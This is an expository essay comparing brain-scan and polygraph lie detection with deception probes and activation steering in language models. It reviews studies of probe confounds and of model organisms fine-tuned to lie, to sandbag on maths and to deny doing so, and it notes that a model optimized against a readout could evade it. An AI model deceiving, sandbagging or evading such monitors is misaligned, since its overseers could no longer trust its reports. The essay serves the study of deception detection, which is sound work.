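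Real suspects differ from volunteers in important ways. Most participants have been healthy young adults lying about something that happened within the hour and did not matter to them. A defendant may be 70 and may have repeated the same story for years. Wagner and colleagues report an experiment in which participants' countermeasures reduced detection accuracy from 100% to 33%.

Israeli researchers have studied the polygraph version of the concealed information test in real criminal cases, which gives some idea of how it can perform outside the laboratory. In an early mock-crime experiment, the psychologist David Lykken detected 88% of the guilty participants and wrongly accused none of the innocent ones. Ben-Shakhar reports that in two studies of police cases, the test wrongly flagged only 2% and 5% of innocent people but missed 42% and 20% of the guilty. He points out that the police used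 only about two questions per case, far fewer than he recommends, and gave the test straight after another polygraph examination, which may have dulled people's responses. Some of the errors might therefore be avoidable, but a laboratory experiment would not have revealed them.

### Companies and courts

Two American companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, began selling fMRI lie detection in 2006. No Lie MRI proposed uses in insurance fraud cases, public trust in political leaders and dating. The company also helped fund the experiment by Hakun and colleagues, whose results cast doubt on what such scans measure.

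U.S. courts have refused to admit the scans as evidence in at least three cases. In 2010, a New York judge rejected a scan meant to support a witness in an employment dispute, because deciding whom to believe is the jury's job.

In the second case, Lorne Semrau, on trial for defrauding Medicare, offered scans by Cephos as evidence that he had not meant to break the law. The company scanned him three times. One session indicated deception, but Cephos discounted it, saying he was tired. Wagner and colleagues recount that the head of the company conceded that the scans could not show whether Semrau had answered any specific question truthfully. The trial court excluded the scans, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2012.

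Also in 2012, a Maryland judge excluded a scan that Gary Smith, the defendant in a murder trial, had offered to support his testimony. That court applied the Frye standard, which requires that scientists in the field generally accept a method. Federal courts, as in Semrau's case, use the Daubert standard, under which a judge also considers whether researchers have tested the method and whether its error rate is known. Nobody knew the error rate of fMRI lie detection outside the laboratory.

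Proponents respond that the alternatives are poor too. Ben-Shakhar notes that people, including professionals, mostly detect lies no better than chance, and jurors have little else to go on. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that courts cannot delay a verdict until the science improves, so excluding an imperfect test may only give more weight to worse evidence. Langleben and colleagues, who compared fMRI directly with the polygraph, add that people still use the polygraph despite heavy criticism.

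This argument works only if the scan is more accurate than a juror's guess in the case at hand, and nobody has established that it is. A juror who learns that a scan is "90% accurate" may also trust it far more than the base rate justifies.

Proponents therefore want large controlled trials, like those for a medical test, to measure how often the scans are wrong for the kinds of people courts or employers would scan. Many scientists who have reported high accuracy in the laboratory agree that this research has to come before the scans are put to use. Such a trial could justify using a scan even if neuroscientists never agreed on why it worked, provided that later cases resembled those in the trial. To deal with the confounds, the trial would need to include innocent people who had handled the stolen ring for honest reasons.

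## The same confound tests on deception probes in language models

A deception probe is a classifier that scores a language model's activations for signs that the model is lying or misleading someone. It is the closest counterpart to a brain-scan lie detector, and confounds in its training examples can cause the same kind of error.

### Training on instructed lies

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used method for training deception probes, which comes from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). The researchers insert the same simple factual statement as the model's response to two different instructions. One is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". They leave out the last five tokens, so the activations come from text such as "The blue whale is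 the", before the claim is complete. They then fit a logistic regression to predict which instruction the model received.

This repeats the instructed-lie design, but Kozel's participants at least denied taking an object they had taken. Here the honest and deceptive responses are identical word for word, and the labels record only what the model was told to do.

The probe nevertheless seemed to detect lies that nobody had asked the model to tell, such as concealing insider trading. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated the work for *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. When they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73%.

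*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares instructed and uninstructed deception directly. Its detector had an overall AUC of 0.94 for one Llama model and 0.98 for a larger one. The AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for lies that a prompt had requested, but between 0.53 and 0.72 for spontaneous lies, so the high overall figures came mostly from the requested lies.

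Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found better transfer in a single 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A probe trained on instructed deception reached at best 89% accuracy on uninstructed responses, compared with 93% for a probe trained on uninstructed deception. Transfer in the other direction was nearly perfect (98%). But when the probe also had to distinguish fabrications from omissions, a probe trained on instructed examples identified only 16% of uninstructed fabrications. Instructed and uninstructed deception seem to have something in common, at least in this model, but a probe's accuracy on one is a poor guide to its accuracy on the other.

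A probe with a very high AUC can still miss many deceptive cases when few false positives are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified claims with an AUC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 57% of the deceptive cases, and at a threshold that flagged 1%, it caught only 19%. A developer who monitors millions of mostly honest responses would need a low false-positive rate, as would an employer scanning mostly honest staff, because otherwise most of the flags could be false.

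In that test, a Gemini model made the falsified claims, and the probe detected the deception from the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the transcripts. This could be useful for monitoring, but it means a high score can reflect what a text contains, whether or not the model being probed is deceiving anyone.

### Truth and its near neighbours

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested earlier probes that classify statements as true or false. Their probes for LLaMA 30B, trained on statements about other subjects, correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37% to 41%. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53% to 60%.

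More training on negations might fix this. Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objection is harder to answer. Researchers can only train a probe on statements whose truth they are sure of, and nearly all such statements are also commonly believed, easy to check online and acceptable to say. A probe that responded to "true and commonly believed" would do as well on this data as one that responded to truth. The difference would matter for disputed claims, where people would most want a lie detector.

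They also argue that an accurate probe need not reveal what the model believes. Suppose a man's uncle is always wrong about whether share prices will rise or fall. The man can make accurate forecasts by reversing everything his uncle says, but those forecasts are not his uncle's opinions. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate information from activations even if the model uses those activations differently or not at all.

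In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed conditions for calling a representation belief-like. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested four of these conditions in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They found that probes in large models were accurate, steering along the probes' directions changed the models' behaviour, and training on diverse data gave directions consistent across subjects. Coherence, roughly how well the scores of related statements fit together, was only moderate.

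This answers the worry about the uncle better than the worry about common belief. A model could represent what most people believe and use that representation in its answers, and a probe that reads the representation would still be accurate on uncontroversial facts.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much such an ambiguity can matter. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The required answer therefore always matches the true value with an ally and is always its opposite with a rival. A probe fitted only to ally trials could be measuring either the true value or the required answer.

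Jayabahu trained a Gemma model until it lied to every rival. The probe fitted to ally trials then had an AUC of 0.006 for the true value on rival trials, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the required answer. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for the true value on the same activations, so a probe's failure is weak evidence that the information has gone. The 1.000 doesn't show that the model believed anything, because the second probe had about twice as many examples and may simply have detected a copy of the value in the prompt.

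### Truths told in character

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of discriminant validity. The researchers collected 8,916 responses from three models. Half came from the ordinary assistant, and half from the same models playing 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, for example, the assistant said the landing was real, while the model playing a conspiracy theorist said the government had faked it.

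Most of the eight earlier probes separated these true and false answers well. But every false answer followed a prompt that assigned a character, and every true one followed "You are a helpful assistant", so a probe could have told them apart by detecting the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore put both answers after the character's prompt and scored them again. This control has the same purpose as Lee and colleagues' game without lies.

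They also built three tests, each of which sets truth against something that usually goes with it: the more likely answer, the belief of the character the model is playing, or compliance with instructions. In the compliance test, a prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets and offer "(13)" and "[11]". A probe should score "(13)" higher if it detects truth and "[11]" higher if it detects compliance.

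These are some of the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.50 is chance and anything lower means that the probe tends to rate the false answers as more truthful:

| Training examples for the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
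| Stories with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three confound tests. All but one scored below chance on compliance, and the exception scored 0.00 when the truth conflicted with a character's belief.

Compliance cannot explain all the failures. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt did worst on the compliance test, but the character's prompt hardly affected it, even though the true answer goes against the instructions there too. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three confound tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt, so some other confound must be responsible for that failure.

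The new probe's training data included questions where the prompt required a wrong answer, so its perfect score on compliance is expected. Its score of 0.98 on the characters is better evidence because the training data included no role-play, and that score was at least 0.90 in all three models. The probe may still depend on untested confounds.

### From prompted lies to trained ones

Cooney and colleagues tested how the accuracy of deception detectors varies with model size, and then whether the detectors generalise to models trained to lie. In the first test, they asked 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, trivia questions under prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Four detectors all tended to be more accurate on more capable models, with rank correlations between capability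 and accuracy of 0.41 to 0.71.

To test generalisation, they fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to make 13 "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a problem for researchers to study. Some treated the user as female but denied knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately did badly on maths questions in English and denied doing so.

A model trained to deny something might not believe it, since it could have learned the denial as a reflex or come to accept the denial. Cooney and colleagues therefore kept only training examples where the model's written reasoning revealed the belief, then tested some of the models on unfamiliar tasks. For instance, a model that believes the user is a woman should translate "I went to the bakery" into French using "allée", not "allé". Models with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of such tasks for the older Qwen and 78% for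 the newer one.

Detection was much worse on these models, even though the researchers retrained the detectors for each one. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers classified as honest, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
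|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's balanced accuracy on trained lies was close to chance, but its AUC was 0.75, so it scored a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time. The low accuracy was partly due to the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations.

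To test whether fine-tuning was to blame, they also used a prompt to produce the gender-related behaviour instead. The "Did you lie?" probe then did well, scoring 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline. The other two detectors did badly even with the prompt, which suggests that they could not detect this kind of lie at all.

A fourth detector, a language model that judged the written reasoning, kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This comparison favours the judge, because the researchers selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that no current detector can justify a confident claim about what a model believes, though a moderately accurate one could still help auditors who have other evidence.

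### One probe for every kind of lie

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether a single probe generalises across different kinds of deception. They trained 2,000 probes on a Gemma model, varying the instructions, facts, layers and selection of tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the subject of the facts for 2.5%. In a larger Llama model, instructions accounted for 71.0%.

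They infer that the probes detect an intention to deceive, since the content of the statements hardly matters. But a probe that detected the instruction itself, or the model taking on an unusual role, would produce the same result.

One of their own examples supports this alternative. The model was prompted to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. It truthfully answered a question about software faults in the 737 MAX, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Greene and Paxton's brain scans had a similar problem with people who could have cheated but honestly reported a loss. The standard probe also flagged harmless fiction, which is a failure of discriminant validity.

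On ten sets of deceptive and honest responses, the standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative probe averaged 0.721. The average rose to 0.797 when the best probe was chosen separately for each set from those trained on particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or bluffing.

That last figure is inflated because Natarajan and colleagues picked each winning probe after seeing the results. When they chose the best probe using half of each set, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial examples of 16 kinds of deception, the probe designed for the kind in question beat the standard one in 12 cases. Matching the probe to the kind of deception therefore seems to help, but it requires knowing in advance which kind to expect.

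*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also found that detection depends on the kind of lie, with no consistent order of difficulty among fabrication, exaggeration and omission. *Rift* (2026), however, reports more encouraging results. A probe trained on one family of models worked on others, and a probe trained only on English lies had an AUC of 1.000 in four other languages. This generalisation is impressive, but it is not evidence of discriminant validity, because a probe that detects a confound will also transfer perfectly if the lies have the same confound in every language.

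### Scanners and probes compared

| | Brain scans | Deception probes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 33 people in Lee and colleagues' analysis | 8,916 responses from three models in von Klinski and colleagues' dataset |
| Control conditions | Each new one needs more time in the scanner | Researchers can insert the same answer after many different prompts |
| Knowledge of the truth | The experimenter knows what the person took and can assume they remember | The researcher knows the fact but has to check that the model does |
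| Repeat measurement | People tire and remember earlier sessions | The same text gives the same activations, so researchers vary the prompts |
| Access to the system | Changes in blood oxygen, averaged over many neurons | Every activation, if the developer permits it |

Matched controls are the clearest advantage of working with models. A person can't say the same sentence in two states of mind without remembering the first attempt, but a researcher can run this comparison on a model thousands of times. These large numbers are partly misleading, because thousands of responses from three models make the estimates for those models precise but provide little evidence about a fourth. Lee and colleagues, by comparison, studied 33 separate brains.

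Repeated measurements can also mislead if the probe is refitted each time. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 different prompts for the secret-value game and fitted a new probe for each. The AUCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as though the prompts had greatly changed the model's activations. With one fixed probe, they ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000, so much of the apparent change came from refitting the probe.

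Researchers can also check a model's beliefs in ways that would be impractical with a person, such as asking the same question under a neutral prompt or setting hundreds of tasks that depend on the answer, but these checks are only partial. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a dataset that counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. Meeting these conditions shows that the model can produce the right answer in one context, but not that it represents that answer while giving the wrong one.

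### What counts as a lie

A person who denies taking the ring in their locker is saying something they know to be false. This definition of lying is harder to apply to a model playing a flat-earther. Von Klinski and colleagues count the model's claim that the Earth is flat as a lie because it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, and because a user would see the same falsehood whatever the model's reasons. Their standard would also count an actor's false lines on stage as lies. If we judge by the character's beliefs instead, a low score from a deception probe could be correct for the flat-earther's claim.

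Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are not enough on their own. Cooney and colleagues point out that their own solution is circular, because confirming that a model organism believes the opposite of what it says requires already having another way to detect the lie. The lies that are hardest to detect are therefore left out of the test.

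Testing for knowledge instead of lying avoids part of this problem. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the concealed information test to activations. The method averages the difference in activations between correct answers and wrong options to get a direction, then scores each option of a new question along it. Across eight models instructed to hide what they knew, it identified the right answer with 70% to 87% accuracy, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models could not answer. As with the polygraph version, recognizing the answer does not prove an intention to conceal it. Optimizing a model against a readout can also make the readout unreliable, because the model may learn to change the activations the readout uses without changing its behavior.

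Realistic examples are scarce in research on people too. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) found that 64% of reports studied outright fabrication, although everyday deception more often mixes lies with truths. EleutherAI, a research group, noted that most of the lies in a lie-detection contest for language models were factual claims that a judge could check. Anthropic writes on its Alignment Science Blog that a lie detector scores only assertions, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

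### From deception to broader traits

Readouts of broader traits and states, such as Martorell and Bianchi's readout of wellbeing, often start from a similar pair of instructions. The failures of deception probes are a good reason to test these readouts for the same confounds, but they don't show that the readouts fail. Truth and compliance may be so closely linked in models' activations because developers train models to be honest. Happiness may have no such link with compliance, though it could be linked with other things.

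The control with two answers after one prompt is easy to adapt to sycophancy. Researchers could write a flattering review and a candid review of the same poem, then test both after a prompt that asks for encouragement and after one that asks for bluntness. A readout of flattery should score the flattering review higher both times. If the higher score instead goes to whichever review does what the prompt asks, the readout has the same fault as the probes that scored "[11]" higher.

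Even if probes could reliably detect deception, that would not validate using them to measure broader traits. A lie is a single statement that researchers can compare with the facts. Even a perfect lie detector would have to score a representative range of conversations to measure how honest a model is. For a model's wellbeing, researchers have no known correct answers to check a probe against.

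## What changing the measured quantity shows about causes

A readout with no confounds could still measure something that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle back up doesn't prevent it. To find out whether an attitude or a trait causes behaviour, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes too. Psychologists have often tried this with indirect measures, and Machery lists the lack of evidence for causal influence as one of these measures' four main faults.

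### Changing people's implicit scores

*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 experiments with 87,418 participants. Each experiment randomly assigned people to different procedures and gave them an indirect test, usually an IAT. Some procedures tried to weaken an association directly, for example by showing people pictures of admired Black people and disliked White people. Others took an indirect approach, such as asking people to take the perspective of a Black person. Researchers also gave people goals, such as showing no bias on the test, or occupied them with a demanding mental task.

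The table gives the average change in implicit scores compared with a neutral condition, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean less bias.

| Procedure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Goal to weaken the bias | −0.29 | −0.37 to −0.21 |
| Weaken the association directly | −0.23 | −0.30 to −0.16 |
| Weaken the association indirectly | −0.23 | −0.30 to −0.16 |
| Strengthen the association directly | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.28 |
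| Demanding mental task | 0.24 | 0.07 to 0.40 |
| Threat | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Positive mood | −0.06 | −0.24 to 0.11 |

These changes are small. In Pennington's sample, where race IAT scores averaged 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.35, a reduction of 0.23 standard deviations would lower the average to 0.29. The true effects may be even smaller, because results that missed statistical significance appeared only about 37% as often as they should have.

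Behaviour mostly changed even less. Researchers measured it in 94 of the 571 samples, for example by recording how close participants sat to a Black person or asking how much chocolate they ate. Procedures that directly weakened an association changed behaviour by only 0.10 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.20). The exception was threat, such as reminding people of their own death. Six threat procedures changed behaviour by 0.39 standard deviations but had almost no effect on implicit scores (0.05).

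Forscher and colleagues also used mediation analysis to estimate how much of a procedure's effect on behaviour passes through the implicit score. This analysis multiplies the procedure's effect on the score by the association between score and behaviour after accounting for the procedure. In the 63 samples with enough data, they found no significant effect through the score. The association between score and behaviour is still a correlation, even in a randomized experiment, because the researchers assigned people to procedures and not to scores.

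The changes in implicit scores also faded quickly. In 2016, Calvin Lai, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, and other colleagues tested nine procedures that all reduced bias immediately but had little or no effect a few days later. According to a post on Replication Index, people's scores in that research correlated at only 0.22 to 0.30 when they retook the test within days. This noise doesn't explain the fading, because random errors mostly cancel out in a group's average, and the same test had detected the effect on the first day.

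### Weak causes or weak experiments?

One explanation for these results is that the associations do not drive behaviour. Forscher and colleagues suggest that an association may be a "scar" left by concepts that often occur together in a person's surroundings. Someone who sees many news reports linking a group with crime will associate the two, but other effects of that environment may determine how they treat the group. The IAT could still predict behaviour, because scores and behaviour would both reflect the same environment, but training people to get lower scores would not change how they act.

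Two of the researchers, Patrick Forscher and Patricia Devine, had changed their minds considerably. In 2012, they had relied on correlational studies to argue that implicit bias makes people complicit in discrimination without realizing it.

They present the scar explanation as only one possibility, and it leaves some findings unexplained. For example, implicit scores are less closely related to behaviour among people with better working memory, which fits what Axt and his collaborators found for executive function. Experiments on new attitudes, which the meta-analysis excluded, also give more support to a causal role. Colin Smith, Kate Ratliff and Brian Nosek told people about unfamiliar policy proposals and randomly attributed them to Democrats or Republicans. Implicit attitudes statistically accounted for the whole effect of the attribution on explicit attitudes, both immediately and five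 days later, although this outcome was another attitude measure rather than behaviour.

The other explanation is that the experiments were too weak to detect an effect on behaviour. In the studies Forscher and colleagues collected, implicit scores and behaviour correlated at 0.09. If this correlation were entirely causal, lowering implicit scores by 0.23 standard deviations would change behaviour by 0.23 × 0.09, or about 0.02 standard deviations. Noise in the indirect test lowers this estimate, and correcting for a reliability of 0.50 doubles it to 0.04.

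A two-group experiment would need almost 20,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.04. If the 94 samples with a behavioural task were of average size, they had about 14,000 participants in total, divided among several kinds of procedure. Researchers observed a change of 0.10 after weakening associations directly. This is compatible with an effect of 0.04 through the implicit attitude, and also with the scar account if the pictures affected behaviour in some other way.

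The threat experiments show that the behavioural tasks could detect a moderate change. But that change, 0.39, is about ten times the one we would expect here, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the tasks could detect the smaller one.

Some procedures also changed the score without changing the attitude. Giving participants a goal of weakening their bias had the largest effect in the table, but in some of these experiments the researchers told participants to fake the test. In one, Germans had to produce a pro-Turkish score. There is little reason to expect that faking a score would make them friendlier towards Turkish people, so the experiment cannot test whether the underlying attitude matters.

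The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that a short exercise to reduce implicit bias will not change behaviour much, but weak evidence that the associations have no effect on behaviour. Only 17 of the samples (3%) used procedures lasting more than one session, and 82% consisted entirely of university students. Forscher and colleagues recommend first finding a procedure that reliably changes associations, perhaps in political psychology, where attitudes and behaviour are more closely related.

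### Adding and removing a direction

Psychologists can't set an association to a chosen strength. They can only give people an experience meant to change it, and that experience may also affect behaviour in other ways. Prompting a language model to be happy has the same problem, since the prompt may change both the readout and the response without one causing the other.

With activations, the researcher can leave the prompt alone and change the number that the readout measures. In steering, they add a multiple of the trait direction at one or more layers while the model writes:

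new activation = old activation + α × direction

The number α sets the strength of the manipulation. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the direction from sad to happy was (0.6, 0.8), and a text with the activation (2, 1) had a readout of 2.0. With α = 3, the activation becomes (3.8, 3.4) and the readout rises to 5.0. The manipulation certainly changed the score, whereas a psychologist has to check this with another noisy test. It is still uncertain whether the score measures happiness.

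Ablation removes the direction instead:

new activation = old activation − (old activation · direction) × direction

For the same text, ablation gives (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and the readout is zero. Steering with a negative α lowers every readout by the same amount, so a text that scored higher than another still does. Ablation sets every readout to zero, which removes the differences between texts. It can therefore test whether the model needs those differences to behave as it does, while steering tests whether changing the readout is enough to change the behaviour.

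A readout of zero is not necessarily neutral. In the example, the sad responses averaged 1.4 and the happy ones 6.4, so ablation, which sets the readout to zero, puts it below the average for sad responses. A researcher who wants to remove the differences without making everything sadder could set every readout to 3.9, halfway between the two averages.

A lack of effect is also hard to interpret. If a model flatters users just as often after researchers remove a flattery direction at one layer, later layers may have recovered the information from other parts of the activation. Removing the direction at every layer makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

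In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied why Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes appears to react emotionally. They found internal representations of emotion concepts and explored what these mean for behaviour relevant to alignment, which is whether a model acts as its developers intend.

Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, thinks the emotion experiments show that a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention could be useful for language models. It also notes that researchers can inspect every component of a model, but the principles by which the components work together remain unclear.

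### Steering ten personality traits

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested steering on personality more fully. They built a difference-of-averages direction for each end of each Big Five dimension, such as outgoing and solitary for extraversion, and kept half of their forty questions per trait for testing.

They then steered the model at a single layer and had GPT-4.1-mini rate each response for the trait from 0 to 100. These are the average ratings for five of the ten directions:

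| Direction | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Steering changed how outgoing and nervous the responses were by 75 to 90 points, far more than any procedure changed people in Forscher's meta-analysis. The model was already so dependable that steering with positive values of α had little room to raise its dependability rating. Subtracting the dependable direction lowered the rating by 25 points, so the direction had some effect.

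Feng and colleagues attribute the small effect on self-interest to safety training that makes the model resist. The effect might also be small because the direction is poor. If the model gave mostly unselfish answers even when prompted to be selfish, the difference between the two averages would contain little selfishness. Checking the ratings of the answers used to build the direction would help distinguish between these explanations.

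They also added the outgoing direction while subtracting the compassionate one, which kept extraversion high but lowered agreeableness on a personality questionnaire they had adapted into scenarios. This is some evidence of discriminant validity, since it would have been impossible if both directions only made the responses warmer. However, the nervous and careless directions were somewhat similar, so steering towards one trait may also increase the other.

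### How reliably does steering work?

A direction can pass every test as a readout and still have little effect on behaviour. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues steered their Qwen and Llama models with occupational-role vectors they had already tested for convergent and discriminant validity. They counted an answer as a success if a judge found it coherent and fully in role.

On Qwen, steering alone raised the success rate by up to 22.8 percentage points over the unsteered model. On Llama, it raised the rate by at most 7.0 points and did about 20 points worse than a role prompt alone. Yet the Llama vectors were very repeatable. When the researchers split 30 extractions of the same vector into random halves and averaged each half, the two averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99 for every role.

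Despite the failure on Llama, the model may still use these directions. The researchers injected the vectors at three layers in Qwen but only one in Llama, and they started after the model had processed the prompt and chosen its first word. Another layer or an earlier start might have worked better. They fixed their rule for choosing the layer and strength in advance, which makes the results more trustworthy, but the rule may not have found the best settings.

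Steering was more useful when combined with a role prompt. In the settings where answers stayed coherent, adding weak steering along the vector raised the success rate by 5.0 to 7.8 points over the prompt alone. But it did not slow the model's drift out of its role over 30 turns of conversation.

Average gains can also hide failures on particular inputs. Suppose steering raises a model's flattery by 10 points on average. It might add 10 points to every response, or add 30 points to 60% of responses and take 20 points from the other 40%. A developer could rely on steering to work in the next conversation only in the first case.

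For each of 20 user messages, Martorell and Bianchi generated one response steered towards a state such as happiness and another steered away from it, at each of three steering strengths. A judge then chose which response in each pair expressed the state better. The judge chose the intended response 82% of the time for the median combination of model and state, and 63% for the worst. Guessing would give 50%. This is some evidence that steering along these directions changes how strongly a response expresses the state, although a fair number of individual comparisons went the wrong way.

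Sampedro Mazon and colleagues cite two studies that found similar variation. Tan and colleagues (2024) found that the effects of steering differ between inputs and behaviours, and Da Silva and colleagues (2025) found that they differ between models. Researchers also disagree about whether it is possible to predict which directions will work. Braun and colleagues found that directions steered better when they separated the two sets of examples well, but Bas and Novak found that separation did not predict success.

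### From a steering effect to a valid readout

If adding a flattery direction to a model's activations makes the model flatter people, that is good evidence that the readout along that direction measures flattery. This evidence is stronger than any available for the IAT, but the conclusion needs more support.

Sadeghi and Becker found that the best directions for reading and steering usually differ, so researchers have to use the same direction for both. A team that reads with a trained probe but steers with a difference of averages has tested two directions, and may not have validated either.

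Any large change to a model's activations may alter its behaviour, so researchers need to compare the trait direction with random directions of the same length. Martorell and Bianchi shifted models' ratings of their own states as expected in 25 of 32 cases, and they ran this control on two of the models with 20 random directions. Only 4 of the 8 effects they tested were larger than those of all 20 random directions. A trait direction that is no better than random has a 1 in 21 chance of beating all 20, so the four effects that passed are much more convincing than the four that did not.

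A random direction is also a weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it will be nearly at right angles to almost everything the model represents. A harder test would use directions for other real differences, such as the difference between formal and informal writing. If the formality direction increases flattery as much as the flattery direction does, the effect is not specific to the flattery direction.

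Strong steering can have side effects, such as making a model ramble or repeat itself, and a judge may rate the rambling as nervous. A direction thought to represent flattery might also represent agreement, so steering along it might only make the model less willing to correct people.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues guarded against this by scoring every answer for all six of their roles and by asking a judge who did not know the intended role to identify it. Researchers could do the same for flattery by rating steered responses for coherence, factual accuracy and several other traits. They should also include cases where flattering the user means disagreeing with them, such as when a user says their own excellent poem is worthless, because a model that flatters will disagree and one that only avoids corrections will not.

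Steering may move activations far outside their usual range. Suppose activations typically have a length of 100, but their readouts for flattery vary between conversations with a standard deviation of only 2. A push equal to only 10% of the typical length would move the readout by five standard deviations. The model's response to such an extreme value may be a poor guide to how it responds to normal ones.

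Researchers can't estimate the effect of a small change just by scaling down the effect of a large one. In Feng's results for nervousness, raising α from −1 to 0 added 6.4 points, raising it from 0 to 1 added 32.6, and raising it from 1 to 2 added 51.2. To find out what happens in the normal range, researchers should measure the readout's standard deviation across ordinary conversations and then steer by half, one and two times that amount.

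Even if small changes along a direction affect a model's behavior, the direction may explain little of the difference between one conversation and another. Suppose that raising the readout by one ordinary standard deviation adds 3 points to a model's flattery, and that flattery has a standard deviation of 15 points across conversations. Changes in the readout then cause (3 ÷ 15)², or 4%, of the variance in flattery. That share would still be 4% even if a strong enough push along the direction could raise flattery to 100.

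A version of ablation can test this more directly. Researchers could run a thousand conversations under the same system prompt, then run them again while holding the readout at its average. If the readout causes much of the ordinary variation in flattery, flattery should vary much less in the second run. They would also need a separate run that holds a control direction at its average, because any interference might make the responses more alike.

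The hardest objection is that an intervention can act through a pathway the model does not normally use. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues cite Makelov and colleagues (2024) for this warning. Imagine an activation with only two numbers. The first is 1 when the model is about to flatter the user and −1 when it isn't, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in ordinary conversations, but raising it would cause the model to flatter them.

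The direction (1, 1) would pass both obvious tests. Its readout separates flattery from candour perfectly because of the first number, and steering along it produces flattery because of the second. But the differences the readout detects in ordinary conversations have no effect on whether the model flatters. Ablation could also be misleading, because removing this direction from the activation (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5). Any change in behaviour could then come from the second number, which was 0 before the ablation.

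One solution is to remove any part of the direction along which ordinary activations do not vary, then steer with what remains. In this example that leaves (1, 0), which detects flattery as well as before, but steering with it no longer produces flattery. A plain difference of averages would have given (1, 0) from the start. The danger is greater when researchers search for the direction with the strongest steering effect, because the search may select one that works through the second number.
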